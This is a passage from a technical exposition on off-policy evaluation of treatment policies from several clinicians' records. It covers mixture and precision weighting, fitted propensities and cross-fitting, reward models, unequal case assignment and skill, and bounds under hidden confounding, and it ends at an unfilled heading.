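With one step, the target is exactly 1.125 times A's policy minus 0.125 times B's, and the correction removes all the noise. After ten steps, one can almost always tell from a trajectory which demonstrator produced it. The ratio $P_A/P_{\text{mix}}$ is then close to 2 for nearly all of A's records and close to 0 for nearly all of B's, so it adds little information beyond the label. Under fixed allocation, the number of records with each label does not vary, so the correction has almost no noise to cancel.

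By then it hardly matters for this target either whether one uses mixture weights, precision weighting or A alone. All three rely almost entirely on A's records, and their common variance grows with the horizon because A rarely plays L ten times in a row. B's records badly degrade the estimate only under naive IPS.

The reward-model estimator is harder to extend to sequences of decisions. Its second term averages the model's predictions over what the target policy would do. For a single decision, the evaluator can compute this average from the target's known action probabilities. For a sequence, the evaluator also needs the probabilities of the patient's responses, which are unknown. Treating a trajectory as one draw therefore works for this estimator in the running example, which has a single state, but not on a real ward.

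Kallus and colleagues give a different bound for sequences, without a formal derivation. It applies to discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon and to independently recorded transitions from one state to the next, and it assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar d\,\bar b}\!\left[\left(\frac{d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar d(s)\,\bar b(a\mid s)}\right)^{2}\operatorname{Var}\big(r+\gamma\,v(s')\mid s,a\big)\right]$$

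Here $d_\pi$ and $\bar d$ are the shares of visits to each state under the target and in the data, $s'$ is the next state, and $v(s')$ is the return the target would earn from there. The formula again omits the demonstrator's identity, but its squared ratio now compares visits instead of trajectories. In the running example, an L has a visit ratio of 2 at any horizon, whereas the mixture weight of an all-L trajectory rises from 2.44 at two steps to 5.74 at ten. Mixture weights are therefore a good choice among methods that weight whole trajectories, but an evaluator who trusts the recorded state can aim for a lower variance than any of those methods offers.

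## Propensities fitted from limited demonstrations

The variance figures so far are for an evaluator who knows how likely each demonstrator was to choose L. The hospital has no record of its clinicians' propensities, so it has to fit a model to their decisions, whichever denominator it wants to use.

Separate models can capture differences between clinicians, but each is fitted to only one person's charts, while a pooled model uses all the charts but may not match any individual clinician. Suppose two demonstrators play L with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and each has $m$ recorded decisions. The mean squared error is about $0.24/m$ for a separate fit and $0.01+0.12/m$ for the pooled fit. The 0.01 is the squared distance between each demonstrator's probability and the average, which more data do not reduce. The pooled fit therefore has the lower error when $m$ is below 12, and the separate fit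 has the lower error when $m$ is above 12. For the running example's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the separate fit is better from the first decision.

The count of twelve decisions applies to each state. A clinician with 1,000 decisions spread over 200 kinds of patient averages only five per kind, so a model has to make up for the missing data by assuming that similar patients get similar treatment.

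### How one model's error reaches the weights

Suppose A and B have 20 recorded decisions each. We expect B to choose L twice, but there is a 19% chance that B chooses it exactly three times. B's fitted probability of L is then 0.15 instead of 0.10. This lowers B's own-propensity weight for LL from 100 to 44, but lowers the mixture weight only from 2.44 to 2.40, or about 1.5%. For this error and two others of the same size, the table shows the value each estimate would converge to if the evaluator collected more records without refitting the model.

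| Fitted probability of L | B's own weight for LL | Naive IPS estimate | Mixture weight for LL | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 100 | 0.50 | 2.44 | 0.50 |
| B at 0.15 | 44 | 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.49 |
| B at 0.05 | 400 | 1.25 | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| A at 0.85 | 100 | 0.53 | 2.73 | 0.56 |

If the error is instead in A's model, and A's fit is 0.85 rather than 0.90, A's own weight for LL and the mixture weight both rise by about 12%. The naive IPS estimate rises by only half as much because half of it comes from B's records. Precision weighting relies almost entirely on A, so its estimate also rises, to 0.56, which wrongly puts the target above the demonstrators' average of 0.55. A's fit will be 0.85 or lower in almost a third of samples with 20 decisions.

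For small errors, the relative change in the mixture's denominator $M_T$ is

$$\Delta\log M_T\approx\sum_k\omega_k(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta\log b_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\omega_k(\tau)$ is demonstrator $k$'s share of the trajectory under the balance heuristic. B's share of LL is about 0.012, so even a large relative error in B's model has almost no effect on the mixture probability of LL. The mixture depends mainly on how well each model fits its demonstrator's frequent behavior, which is also what the data determine best. Estimating the probability of LL with a standard error of about 10% of its value takes around 44 recorded decisions from A and around 3,600 from B.

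The protection is weaker when several demonstrators could have produced the trajectory. For the target that plays L and then R, each demonstrator's share is one half. Fitting B at 0.15 then lowers B's own weight by 29% and the mixture weight by 17%.

### Errors that multiply with the horizon

A small error in every action probability becomes a large error in their product. In the appendix of *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Raghu and colleagues, 2018) there is a bound on the resulting bias. It assumes that the evaluator fits the propensities on separate data and that every fitted probability is within a relative error $\delta$ of the true one:

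$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V(\pi)\right|\le\max\left\{\left(\frac{1}{1-\delta}\right)^{T}-1,\;1-\left(\frac{1}{1+\delta}\right)^{T}\right\}V(\pi)$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the estimate can be up to 23% too high after two decisions and 187% too high after ten. Underestimates are less dangerous. If every fitted probability is 10% too large, the estimate is 61% too low after ten decisions, and it can never be more than 100% too low.

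Liu and colleagues use a tree of binary choices to show that the exponential growth in the bound can actually occur. The target policy always goes left, only the leftmost leaf has a reward, and the demonstrator chooses at random. If the fitted probability of going left is $(1-\delta)/2$ instead of 1/2 at each of the $T$ steps, the expected estimate is $(1-\delta)^{-T}$ times the true value.

The bound also holds for the mixture weight, because if every demonstrator's model is within $\delta$ at every step, each fitted trajectory probability is within the stated factors of the true one, and the average of the fitted probabilities is within the same factors of the true average. Averaging protects against errors in B's model but not against repeated errors in A's. For the always-L target over ten steps, fitting A at 0.85 makes the mixture estimate 77% too high.

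In practice, errors at different steps may partly cancel, because the fitted probabilities can be too high for one kind of patient and too low for another. They cannot cancel in the running example, which uses the same fitted number at every step. Liu and colleagues also tested a less extreme case, a simulated navigation task with 15 steps and two behavior policies. An average absolute error as small as 0.06 in the fitted probabilities could change the estimate by more than 50%, even though the estimator was self-normalized.

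### Miscalibrated models of clinicians

Accurate weights require accurate probabilities, and a model can predict the most likely action well while getting the probabilities wrong. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, using the records of sepsis patients in intensive care. The 25 possible actions were combinations of doses of two drugs. The researchers compared each model's predicted probabilities with how often doctors took each action for the most similar patients in held-out data. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

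A neural network's predictions had an average distance from the reference frequencies of 0.213 for the least ill patients and 0.426 for the most ill, who were also the rarest. Some of its predictions were confident and wrong. A nearest-neighbor model, which counts what doctors did for similar patients, had average distances of 0.129 and 0.199 for the same groups. The comparison is biased toward the nearest-neighbor model because the reference frequencies also come from nearest neighbors.

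A second experiment avoids that problem. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups and used data from one to evaluate the treatment policy followed in the other, the target group. The target group's average return gave a direct estimate of that policy's value. With a random division, the mean squared error of self-normalized importance sampling was 2.48 with nearest neighbors and 4.04 with the neural network. When the target group contained only patients who had never received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. This division probably also separated patients by how ill they were.

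Because the study fitted one model to all the doctors' decisions, its results can't show how much of the error came from poor calibration and how much from treating different doctors as if they decided the same way.

Calibration also matters for visit weights, where the evaluator must also estimate the ratio of state visits. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts fitted ratios with a cross-fitted calibration step. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets, the step reduced the average error in the estimated policy value from 2.99 to 0.71. On CartPole, it reduced the error from 0.176 to 0.110.

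### Why a fitted propensity can beat the true one

Fitting the propensity to the same records used for the estimate can give a lower variance than using the true propensity.

Suppose LL appears 85 times in 100 records from A alone, instead of the expected 81. With the true propensities, the estimate for the always-L target is 0.85/0.81 × 0.50, or about 0.525. A sample with too many LLs usually contains too many Ls overall. If 14 of the other records contain one L, the fitted probability of L is 184/200 = 0.92, and the estimate is 0.85/0.92² × 0.50, or about 0.502. The excess of Ls increases both the numerator and the denominator, so most of its effect cancels.

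Zhou and colleagues explain the effect by rewriting the estimator. For single decisions in one state, the fitted propensity of an action is its share of the records, and substituting this gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\hat b(a_i)}\,r_i=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat r(a)$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average recorded reward for action $a$. The estimate no longer depends on how often each action happened to occur. The fitted propensity has the same effect as adding a reward model, even though nobody fitted one.

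For a demonstrator who plays L with probability $b$, fitting a state-only model lowers the large-sample variance of the average LL weight, multiplied by the number of records, from $1/b^2-1$ to $(1/b-1)^2$. For A, the drop is from 0.235 to 0.012. The next table gives the same calculation for equal numbers of records from A and B.

| Estimator | True propensities | Separately fitted propensities |
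|---|---|---|
| Naive IPS | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| Mixture | 0.487 | 0.048 |
| Precision weighting | 0.468 | 0.025 |

These gains are larger than would be likely in most applications, because every LL record in the example has the same return. Fitting corrects only for chance in the demonstrators' choices. Hanna and colleagues point out that it cannot correct for chance in the environment's responses, because their true frequencies are unknown.

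They apply a result by Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007) for general Monte Carlo integration. In large samples, the variance with a fitted propensity is never higher than with the true one if the true policy belongs to the class of models the evaluator fits. Separate state-only models meet this condition here because A and B each ignore the past. They would not meet it if, for example, the true policy depended on a reading that the models omit.

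A state-only pooled model violates the condition because the combined records resemble those of a policy with memory. Fitting this model still lowers the variance to 0.89, from 1.31 with a fixed probability of 0.5, but the estimate remains biased and converges to 0.82. With 200 records its standard deviation is about 0.03, so estimates from repeated samples would cluster closely around a wrong value.

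A pooled model that takes the previous action as an input meets the condition in this two-step example. Its fitted probability of LL equals the observed frequency of LL, so the estimate is exactly 0.50 whenever the data contain at least one LL. The model needs no labels, and in large samples its estimate has even lower variance than that of the mixture with separately fitted models.

### What history costs in small samples

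If only B's records are available, the same method does much worse. The estimate is 0 in the 37% of samples where none of B's 100 records is LL, and 0.50 in the rest. The average over repeated samples is therefore about 0.32, although the estimate with true propensities would be unbiased. Using fitted propensities removes the variation among samples that contain LL but can't compensate for the samples that don't.

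The trade-off that Zhou and colleagues found between variance and small-sample bias comes from a formula for the mean squared error. If the model uses the previous $h$ steps, the error is

$$\frac1n\operatorname{Var}\big(\text{part of } wG \text{ left after fitting}\big)+O\!\left(\frac{(h+1)\,C^{2T}R_{\max}^2}{n^{3/2}\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The first term is the variance, and the second bounds the effect of the bias. There, $C$ is the largest ratio of target to fitted action probability, $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability the fitted model can assign. The second term shrinks faster than the first as data accumulate, but with $C=2$ and $T=10$ decisions, the factor $C^{2T}$ is about a million. The actual bias can be much smaller than this bound, but a hospital with a few hundred long records still can't rely on the large-sample result.

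The experiments by Hanna and colleagues show the same pattern. In a task with five states, two actions and five steps, propensity models that used the previous three or four steps gave inaccurate estimates when data were scarce. With small and medium amounts of data, only the model that used just the current state gave better estimates than the true propensities. As the data grew, the estimates from all the fitted models improved faster than those from the true propensities. The full-history model's error was eventually more than 20 orders of magnitude below the three-step model's. Here a single demonstrator produced the data, so short histories caused no permanent bias.

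Choosing the model that best predicts held-out decisions is sensible, but it doesn't always give the most accurate value estimate. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a neural network with two hidden layers predicted held-out actions best, but one with a single hidden layer gave a value estimate with about 25% lower mean squared error. Early in training, the fitted probabilities of the recorded actions were too low, which made the weights and the estimate too large. Too much training made those probabilities too high and the estimate too low. Stopping too early is therefore more dangerous in a safety test, because it overestimates the policy's value.

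### Fitting on one part of the data and weighting another

Cross-fitting keeps a flexible model from being fitted to the same records it will weight. The evaluator splits the data into folds, fits the model on all but one, uses it to weight only the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold.

At first sight, this should lose the benefit of fitting on the evaluated records. Hanna and colleagues found that a propensity model fitted on separate data gave a higher error than the true propensities in small samples and matched them only as the data grew. Adding extra records to the evaluated ones also made the fitted model less useful, because its probabilities reflected the evaluated records' chance excess or shortage of Ls less closely.

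A single split in one direction has this cost, but rotation largely avoids it. For A's records in the running example, the figures for $n$ times the variance are:

- 0.235 with the true propensities
- 0.012 with a model fitted on the same records
- 0.457 with a model fitted once on a separate set of equal size
- 0.012 with two folds in rotation, in large samples

With rotation, an excess of Ls in one fold raises that fold's estimate and lowers the other fold's, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. The cancellation is less exact in small samples because each model has less data.

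With cross-fitting, a model fitted on another fold can also again give a recorded action probability zero, which never happens when the model counts actions in the evaluated records. B's 20 decisions contain no L in 12% of samples.

Huh and Seo take typical precautions when fitting propensities from limited demonstrations. They fit a separate logistic regression to each demonstrator's data with two folds. For a demonstrator's propensity on someone else's record, they use a model fitted on all of the first demonstrator's data, since the record played no part in the fit. They then mix every predicted distribution with 1% uniform choice and raise any propensity still below 0.001 to that level. If a demonstrator has too few records or only ever took one action, they use uniform choice instead.

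Such floors prevent division by zero but don't make own-propensity weights reliable. With two actions, the 1% blend raises a fitted zero to 0.005, and an LL record from B then gets a weight of 40,000, compared with a mixture weight of about 2.5.

### A reward model as a second safeguard

For single decisions, the reward-model estimator from the previous section offers another form of protection. Kallus and colleagues prove that its efficiency bound $V^*/n$ stays the same when the propensities are unknown. The evaluator can reach the bound with a fitted average propensity $\hat b$ in place of $\bar b$. For fixed fitted models, the bias is

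$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\bar b(a\mid s)}{\hat b(a\mid s)}-1\right)\big(q(s,a)-\hat q(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is the true average reward and $\hat q$ the model's prediction. Each term multiplies an error in the propensity by an error in the reward. If we treat LL as a single action and fit A at 0.85, the plain mixture estimate is too high by 0.06. A reward model that predicts 0.45 for LL instead of 0.50 reduces this error to 0.006.

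The product form explains two of their results. The estimate converges to the true value if either model is right, a property called *double robustness*. It also reaches the efficiency bound if both errors shrink to zero and their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This holds, for example, if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which flexible models can often achieve. Neither result requires a separate model of each demonstrator, since one pooled model can estimate $\bar b$ from all the data.

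Kallus and colleagues tested these methods on two data sets of handwritten digits, treating the propensities as unknown. They fitted the demonstrators' policies and the reward model using logistic regression with two-fold cross-fitting, and repeated each experiment 200 times. Among the baselines on one data set, a precision-weighted estimator with a reward model did best when most records came from the demonstrator far from the target, but the plain mixture did better when most came from the close one. Their own estimators outperformed these baselines. Choosing the reward model to minimize variance usually helped further, especially when overlap was poor, but it did worse than ordinary fitting on one data set when overlap was good.

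Huh and Seo's comparison shows how much estimated propensities can change the ranking. Their estimator beat the three IPS baselines in every configuration with known propensities and won 262 of 276 comparisons with fitted ones. When both methods also used a reward model, their version beat that of Kallus and colleagues in all 92 configurations with known propensities and in 66 with fitted ones. They also found that precision weighting can perform worse than the mixture. An error in a fitted propensity affects precision weighting twice, through the importance weights and through the estimated variances that determine each demonstrator's weight.

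The 262 wins are encouraging because logistic regression cannot exactly represent the demonstrators in those experiments. However, Huh and Seo's optimality theorem assumes known propensities. Errors in fitted propensities generally change the estimator's large-sample distribution. One exception is when a combination of the demonstrators' policies equals the target policy multiplied by its average reward. The design of Huh and Seo's experiments comes close to this favorable case.

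A reward model can also dominate the result. In the sepsis study, adding one made the choice of propensity model almost irrelevant. The two propensity models had errors of 2.04 and 2.02 under the random division, and both had an error of 3.90 under the other division. Under that second division, nearest neighbors without a reward model had only about half as much error. The reward model alone had an error of 3.87, so the combined estimate's error came mostly from the reward model.

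### Models between separate and pooled

Partial pooling lets demonstrators share data without assuming that they are identical. The simplest version adds the demonstrator's identity to a shared model. If $x(s)$ contains the patient's readings, a logistic regression could be

$$\log\frac{b_k(\text{raise}\mid s)}{1-b_k(\text{raise}\mid s)}=\beta\cdot x(s)+u_k$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are the same for every clinician, and $u_k$ describes how readily clinician $k$ raises the dose. For 12 clinicians and ten readings, this model has 22 parameters, while 12 separate regressions with intercepts have 132. The shared model works well if the clinicians differ mainly in how cautious they are. If one of them reacts differently to poor kidney function, $u_k$ cannot account for that, and the fitted probabilities will be wrong for those patients.

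*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses a similar structure for a harder problem, in which the data record who acted but not which action they took. Each demonstrator has a separate policy, but all share one environment. The demonstrator's identity is assumed to affect the next observation only through the action. Mixture weights rely on the same assumption for the patients' responses to cancel.

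A *hierarchical model* lets the data decide how much to share. For each state, a simple version pulls the demonstrator's own frequencies toward the pooled ones:

$$\hat b_k(a\mid s)=\frac{n_k(s,a)+c\,\bar b(a\mid s)}{n_k(s)+c}$$

Here $n_k(s,a)$ counts how often demonstrator $k$ chose action $a$ in state $s$, $n_k(s)$ counts all of that demonstrator's decisions there, and $c$ sets how strongly each demonstrator's fit is pulled toward the pooled one. The evaluator can estimate $c$ from how much the demonstrators differ beyond chance. For the demonstrators with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and 20 decisions each, $c=20$ moves each fit halfway to the pooled one, giving a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.012 for separate fits and 0.016 for the pooled fit. As a demonstrator's data grow, the pull disappears and the fit converges to that demonstrator's own policy, so this model meets the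 condition for the variance result.

With limited data, however, the pull toward the pooled model brings back part of its bias. In the running example with 20 decisions from each demonstrator, even $c=1$ moves a correct fit for A from 0.90 to 0.88. The mixture estimate for the always-L target is then about 4% too high at two steps and 24% too high at ten. A model that improves the individual probabilities can therefore still worsen the estimate for a target that imitates one demonstrator.

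### When the names are missing

If the charts carry no names, the evaluator can try to infer which charts came from the same person. Hu (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposes PG-Kmeans, which fits one policy to each group of trajectories, moves every trajectory to the group whose policy was most likely to produce it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Hu proves that the procedure stops after finitely many steps, but also that several quite different groupings can be equally valid.

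Assigning each record to a single group makes the demonstrators look more different than they are. In the running example, LL goes to one group and RR to the other, while LR and RL fit both equally well. If the mixed records divide evenly, the fitted probabilities of L are 0.91 and 0.09, and the mixture weight for LL is only 2% too low. With true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same procedure gives 0.76 and 0.24. The mixture weight is 18% too low for LL and 32% too high for LR.

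A mixture model avoids this exaggeration by giving each record a probability of belonging to each group. Fitted by maximum likelihood, it is a compact history-based pooled model, since the past affects its predictions only through those probabilities. The evaluator still has to choose the number of groups, and different sets of groups may fit the records equally well. For example, if 60% of the records came from somebody who plays L with probability 0.827 and 40% from somebody who plays it with probability 0.010, all four trajectories would have the same frequencies as with A and B.

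This ambiguity makes own-propensity weights unreliable. An LL record from the second demonstrator would have a weight of about 9,800 under the alternative grouping, instead of B's 100. The mixture weight is 2.44 in both cases because it depends only on the trajectory's average probability. Enough records with at least three decisions each would resolve the ambiguity for two demonstrators of this kind.

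Real behavior may not separate the groups so clearly. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) tries to recover identities from unlabeled episodes, and notes that earlier work usually judges such representations by how well they support prediction or control. In one of its tests, with a simulated robot called Ant, it was hard to tell from the visited states alone which policy was acting.

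## Demonstrators who see different cases or differ in skill

The theorems about combining demonstrators' data let the demonstrators act differently but require two conditions. Every demonstrator's cases must come from one common distribution, and the same action in the same state must lead to the same distribution of rewards, whoever takes it. Kallus and colleagues build these conditions into their setup, and Huh and Seo keep them. Both conditions can fail in a hospital, where senior clinicians may get the sickest patients and some clinicians handle a treatment better than others.

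Li and Luedtke (2021), in *Efficient Estimation under Data Fusion*, give a general rule for combining sources that differ. They split the data into parts, such as which cases arrive, which action each case gets, and what outcome follows. For every part that affects the quantity of interest, the evaluator needs at least one source that matches the target population and must know in advance which sources do. A target policy's value does not depend on how the recorded actions were chosen, so the demonstrators' propensities may differ. The case mix can come from a single source, but the evaluator may combine outcomes across demonstrators only if they have the same distribution given the case and the action. This condition is testable, but Li and Luedtke recommend relying on outside knowledge because choosing sources by a test complicates later inference.

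### Unequal case assignment

Suppose half of all patients are hard cases and each patient needs one decision. Demonstrator A handles 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones, and demonstrator B handles the rest. The target policy always chooses action L. A chooses L with probability 0.9 and B chooses it with probability 0.1, whether the case is hard or easy. The return from L is 0.4 for a hard case and 0.8 for an easy one, so the target policy's true value is 0.60.

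L's true frequency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on hard cases and 0.26 on easy cases. A pooled model recovers both frequencies if case type is an input. The mixture weight, as defined for demonstrators with equal case mixes, uses each demonstrator's overall share of one half, so its denominator is 0.5 for every patient. It therefore counts each hard case 0.74/0.5 = 1.48 times and each easy case 0.52 times.

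| Estimator | Count per hard case | Count per easy case | Estimate | Estimate if A has the easy cases instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mixture with constant shares | 1.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Naive IPS | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision weighting | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

Agarwal and colleagues' proof that balanced IPS is unbiased doesn't apply here, because it assumes a single distribution of cases. The error is dangerous when the demonstrator who resembles the target has been treating the easy patients, since the target then gets credit for those patients' good outcomes. The error doesn't show up in the mean weight, because 1.48 and 0.52 average to 1. To detect it, an evaluator would have to check the mean separately for hard and easy cases.

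Naive IPS stays correct because it weights each record using only the propensities of the demonstrator who produced it. However, A's weighted returns now average 0.48 and B's average 0.72, so B's records break the 2015 bound's condition that no weighted return's expected value may exceed the target's true value. Precision weighting treats the two averages as estimates of the same number. It gives A's records 98.9% of the weight, so it evaluates the policy on a population with 79% hard cases instead of 50%, and its output doesn't show this change.

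The mixture needs shares that depend on the case. If $p_k(s_1)$ is the proportion of demonstrator $k$'s patients who start in state $s_1$, the corrected weight is

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_k\rho_k(s_1)\prod_t b_k(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \rho_k(s_1)=\frac{n_k\,p_k(s_1)}{\sum_j n_j\,p_j(s_1)}$$

$\rho_k(s_1)$ is the fraction of patients starting in $s_1$ who went to demonstrator $k$. An evaluator with labels can estimate it by fitting a model that predicts the demonstrator from the first recorded state. The correction matters more for sequences, where the pooled model can no longer replace it. With two decisions, the true frequency of LL on hard cases is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65. The constant-share mixture gives 0.41 and the pooled model gives about 0.55.

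Even a correct estimate applies only to the recorded mix of cases. If 70% of future patients will be hard cases, the target's value is 0.52, not 0.60, and the evaluator has to reweight the cases as well as the actions. An average also doesn't show which patients a policy suits. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, chose among teaching policies separately for subgroups of students, using only the information available about each student at the start. In a study of 1,288 students in a probability course, this improved learning outcomes by 136% compared with policies chosen by existing selection methods. One subgroup had only 45 students, so the researchers added synthetic trajectories to its data.

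### Different skill

Now suppose both demonstrators see the same cases, but L works better when A takes it. A takes L 90% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.9. B takes it 10% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.3. The target policy always takes L.

With own-propensity weights, A's records average 0.9 and B's average 0.3, so naive IPS gives 0.60. In the pooled data, L has a frequency of 0.5, so each L record gets a weight of 2. Nine in ten of those records are A's, so the pooled estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The mixture also gives 0.84, and the two estimates match for any single decision when the demonstrators see the same cases.

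The two numbers correspond to different assumptions about who will carry out the new policy. If A and B both adopt it and keep their own patients, 60% of patients will have a successful outcome. If A treats nine patients for every one that B treats, the rate will be 84%. Precision weighting gives 86%, which corresponds to A treating 94% of the patients. That split comes from the variances, not from any hospital's plan for who will treat the patients.

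The difference can determine whether a policy passes a safety test. Suppose the alternative to L succeeds with probability 0.7 for either demonstrator. A's current success rate is then 0.88 and B's is 0.66, for an average of 0.77. The pooled estimate of 0.84 suggests an improvement, but if both clinicians adopt the policy, the average falls to 0.60. The success rate for B, who may currently avoid L because of poor results with it, falls from 0.66 to 0.30.

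In *Partially Pooled Propensity Score Models for Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, Lee, Nguyen and Stuart (2019) consider data grouped into clusters such as schools. They explicitly define the effect of a treatment with every individual staying in their current cluster, which matches the 0.60 here. A hospital that intends to send all such patients to A should use only A's records, which give 0.90. If software will set the dose, both clinicians' records may be poor guides, depending on whether A's advantage lies in the step the software takes over or in what A does for the patient afterwards.

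Unequal skill also undermines the result by Kallus and colleagues that the best estimator can ignore who produced a record, because their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. A reward model would have to include the demonstrator, and the evaluator would have to decide whose skill to assume when predicting the target policy's rewards.

### Hidden facts about demonstrators and about patients

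A gap between success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 might have nothing to do with skill, because A's patients may have been healthier in ways the charts don't record. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* notes that patients reach hospitals and physicians by unknown mechanisms, which may be related to unrecorded severity or to how aggressively they seek treatment.

Labels can help with some of this. Suppose the charts in the case-assignment example did not record which cases were hard. The pooled model would estimate only the overall frequency of L, 0.5, and make the same error as the constant-share mixture. Naive IPS would still give 0.60, because neither demonstrator's own choices depended on how hard the case was.

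Problems arise when a demonstrator responds to something the charts omit. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy model in which actions have no effect. A hidden factor $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays fixed for the whole trajectory. The return is $U$, so every policy is worth 0.50. Let the demonstrator's chance of playing L at each step be 2/3 if $U=1$ and 1/3 if $U=0$.

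The table gives the long-run estimates for the always-L target over two steps. In the top row, $U$ describes the demonstrator. A works in a well-staffed ward, where patients do well, and B does not. In the bottom row, $U$ describes the patient, and both demonstrators can see $U$.

| What $U$ describes | Naive IPS | Mixture | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
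| The patient | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When $U$ belongs to the demonstrator, each clinician's records share one value of it. Own-propensity weights for A's records depend only on A's habits, so the hidden factor doesn't bias the estimate. The mixture lacks this protection, even though the evaluator used labels to fit its models, because it gives an LL record the same weight whoever produced it. When $U$ belongs to the patient, both demonstrators choose L half the time overall, so all three denominators are 0.25 and all three estimates are wrong in the same way. Labels don't help, because the patients who got LL were healthier within each clinician's charts.

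Small influences compound over successive steps. If the two probabilities of L were as close as 0.523 and 0.477, the estimate would still reach 0.78 after ten steps. A model that uses the whole history would lower the estimate only to about 0.71.

Research on clustered data draws the same distinction. *A flexible approach for causal inference with multiple treatments* reports that a propensity model with a separate fixed effect for each cluster automatically controls for unmeasured cluster-level factors, but confounders can also exist at the individual level. Adding cluster information doesn't always help. In the simulations of *Random effects modelling versus logistic regression for the inclusion of cluster-level covariates*, ignoring cluster-level confounders in the propensity model gave the smallest bias with 10 clusters of 1,000 or 50 clusters of 200, and including them noticeably helped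 only when clusters were small. The outcome model in that study already had random effects for clusters, which may have left the propensity model little to correct.

When patients are assigned to demonstrators at random, knowing who treated each patient can help correct for patient factors that nobody recorded. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies data in which an outcome is visible only after certain decisions, and treats the decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the outcome only through the decision. If chance assigns patients to A and B, their patients are alike on average, even in unrecorded ways. Any difference in average outcomes must come from what A and B do, which in a hospital includes how skillfully they do it. The method works only if demonstrators decide differently but carry out each decision equally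 well, a condition that holds automatically in the paper's setting but would fail in the skill example above.

### Bounds when patients' hidden factors matter

Without random assignment, an evaluator can ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues assume that, for patients with the same recorded history, changing the hidden factor changes the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor of $\Gamma\ge1$. In the toy example, the odds of L are 2 and 1/2, so $\Gamma$ is 4.

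They conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable if the factor can influence every decision. So they focus on cases where it influences only one known decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient with suspected sepsis arrives. In these cases, if returns are nonnegative, dividing the ordinary estimate by $\Gamma$ gives a simple lower bound. They derive a tighter bound by searching for the worst distribution of outcomes that the limit on $\Gamma$ allows.

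A test of both bounds on a sepsis simulator compared two policies that differed only in whether they started with antibiotics. Starting with antibiotics was better. With data generated at $\Gamma=5$, the tighter bounds separated the two policies up to $\Gamma=5.6$, while the simple bounds overlapped from $\Gamma=1.75$, so only the tighter bounds could have supported the right choice at the true level of confounding. $\Gamma$ can't be determined from real charts, so the evaluator has to ask the clinicians how much unrecorded information could have swayed them.

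How long a hidden factor lasts also matters. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) considers hidden factors that influence a patient's next state but not the reward directly. It shows that if the factor is drawn afresh at every step, two environments can produce identical data while the target's values in them differ by an amount proportional to the horizon. No amount of data can then identify the value, even with a limit on $\Gamma$.

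A hidden factor that stays fixed, such as a genetic condition, affects the data throughout a trajectory. Kausik and colleagues group trajectories by how patients respond, estimate the target's value in each group, and average the estimates, weighted by group size. Their guarantee requires long trajectories and groups that respond differently enough to tell apart. In a sepsis simulation with hidden diabetes status and 60 steps, the method clearly outperformed estimates that ignored the hidden factor. An evaluator may also need to group trajectories by their actions, as the earlier method for unsigned charts did, because responses distinguish types of patient while actions distinguish clinicians.

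Hidden factors that persist over time can cause errors even if the demonstrators ignore them. Kausik and colleagues construct an example in which fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates each state's value by regression, misses almost all of the target's value as the horizon grows. Trajectory weights remain unbiased here because the probabilities of the patient's responses still cancel. This is a reason to prefer them to visit weights when the recorded state is incomplete but the clinicians knew nothing beyond what the charts contain.

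*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces work on sensitivity bounds from single decisions to unlimited horizons and to estimators that fit into standard software pipelines. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which supplies the unlimited-horizon bounds, notes that hidden confounders are generally present in the fields that most need off-policy evaluation, such as healthcare. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) computes the smallest and largest values consistent with the data and an assumed causal structure. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses hidden confounders together with differences between the recorded population and the one that will receive the policy.

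### Habits that drift

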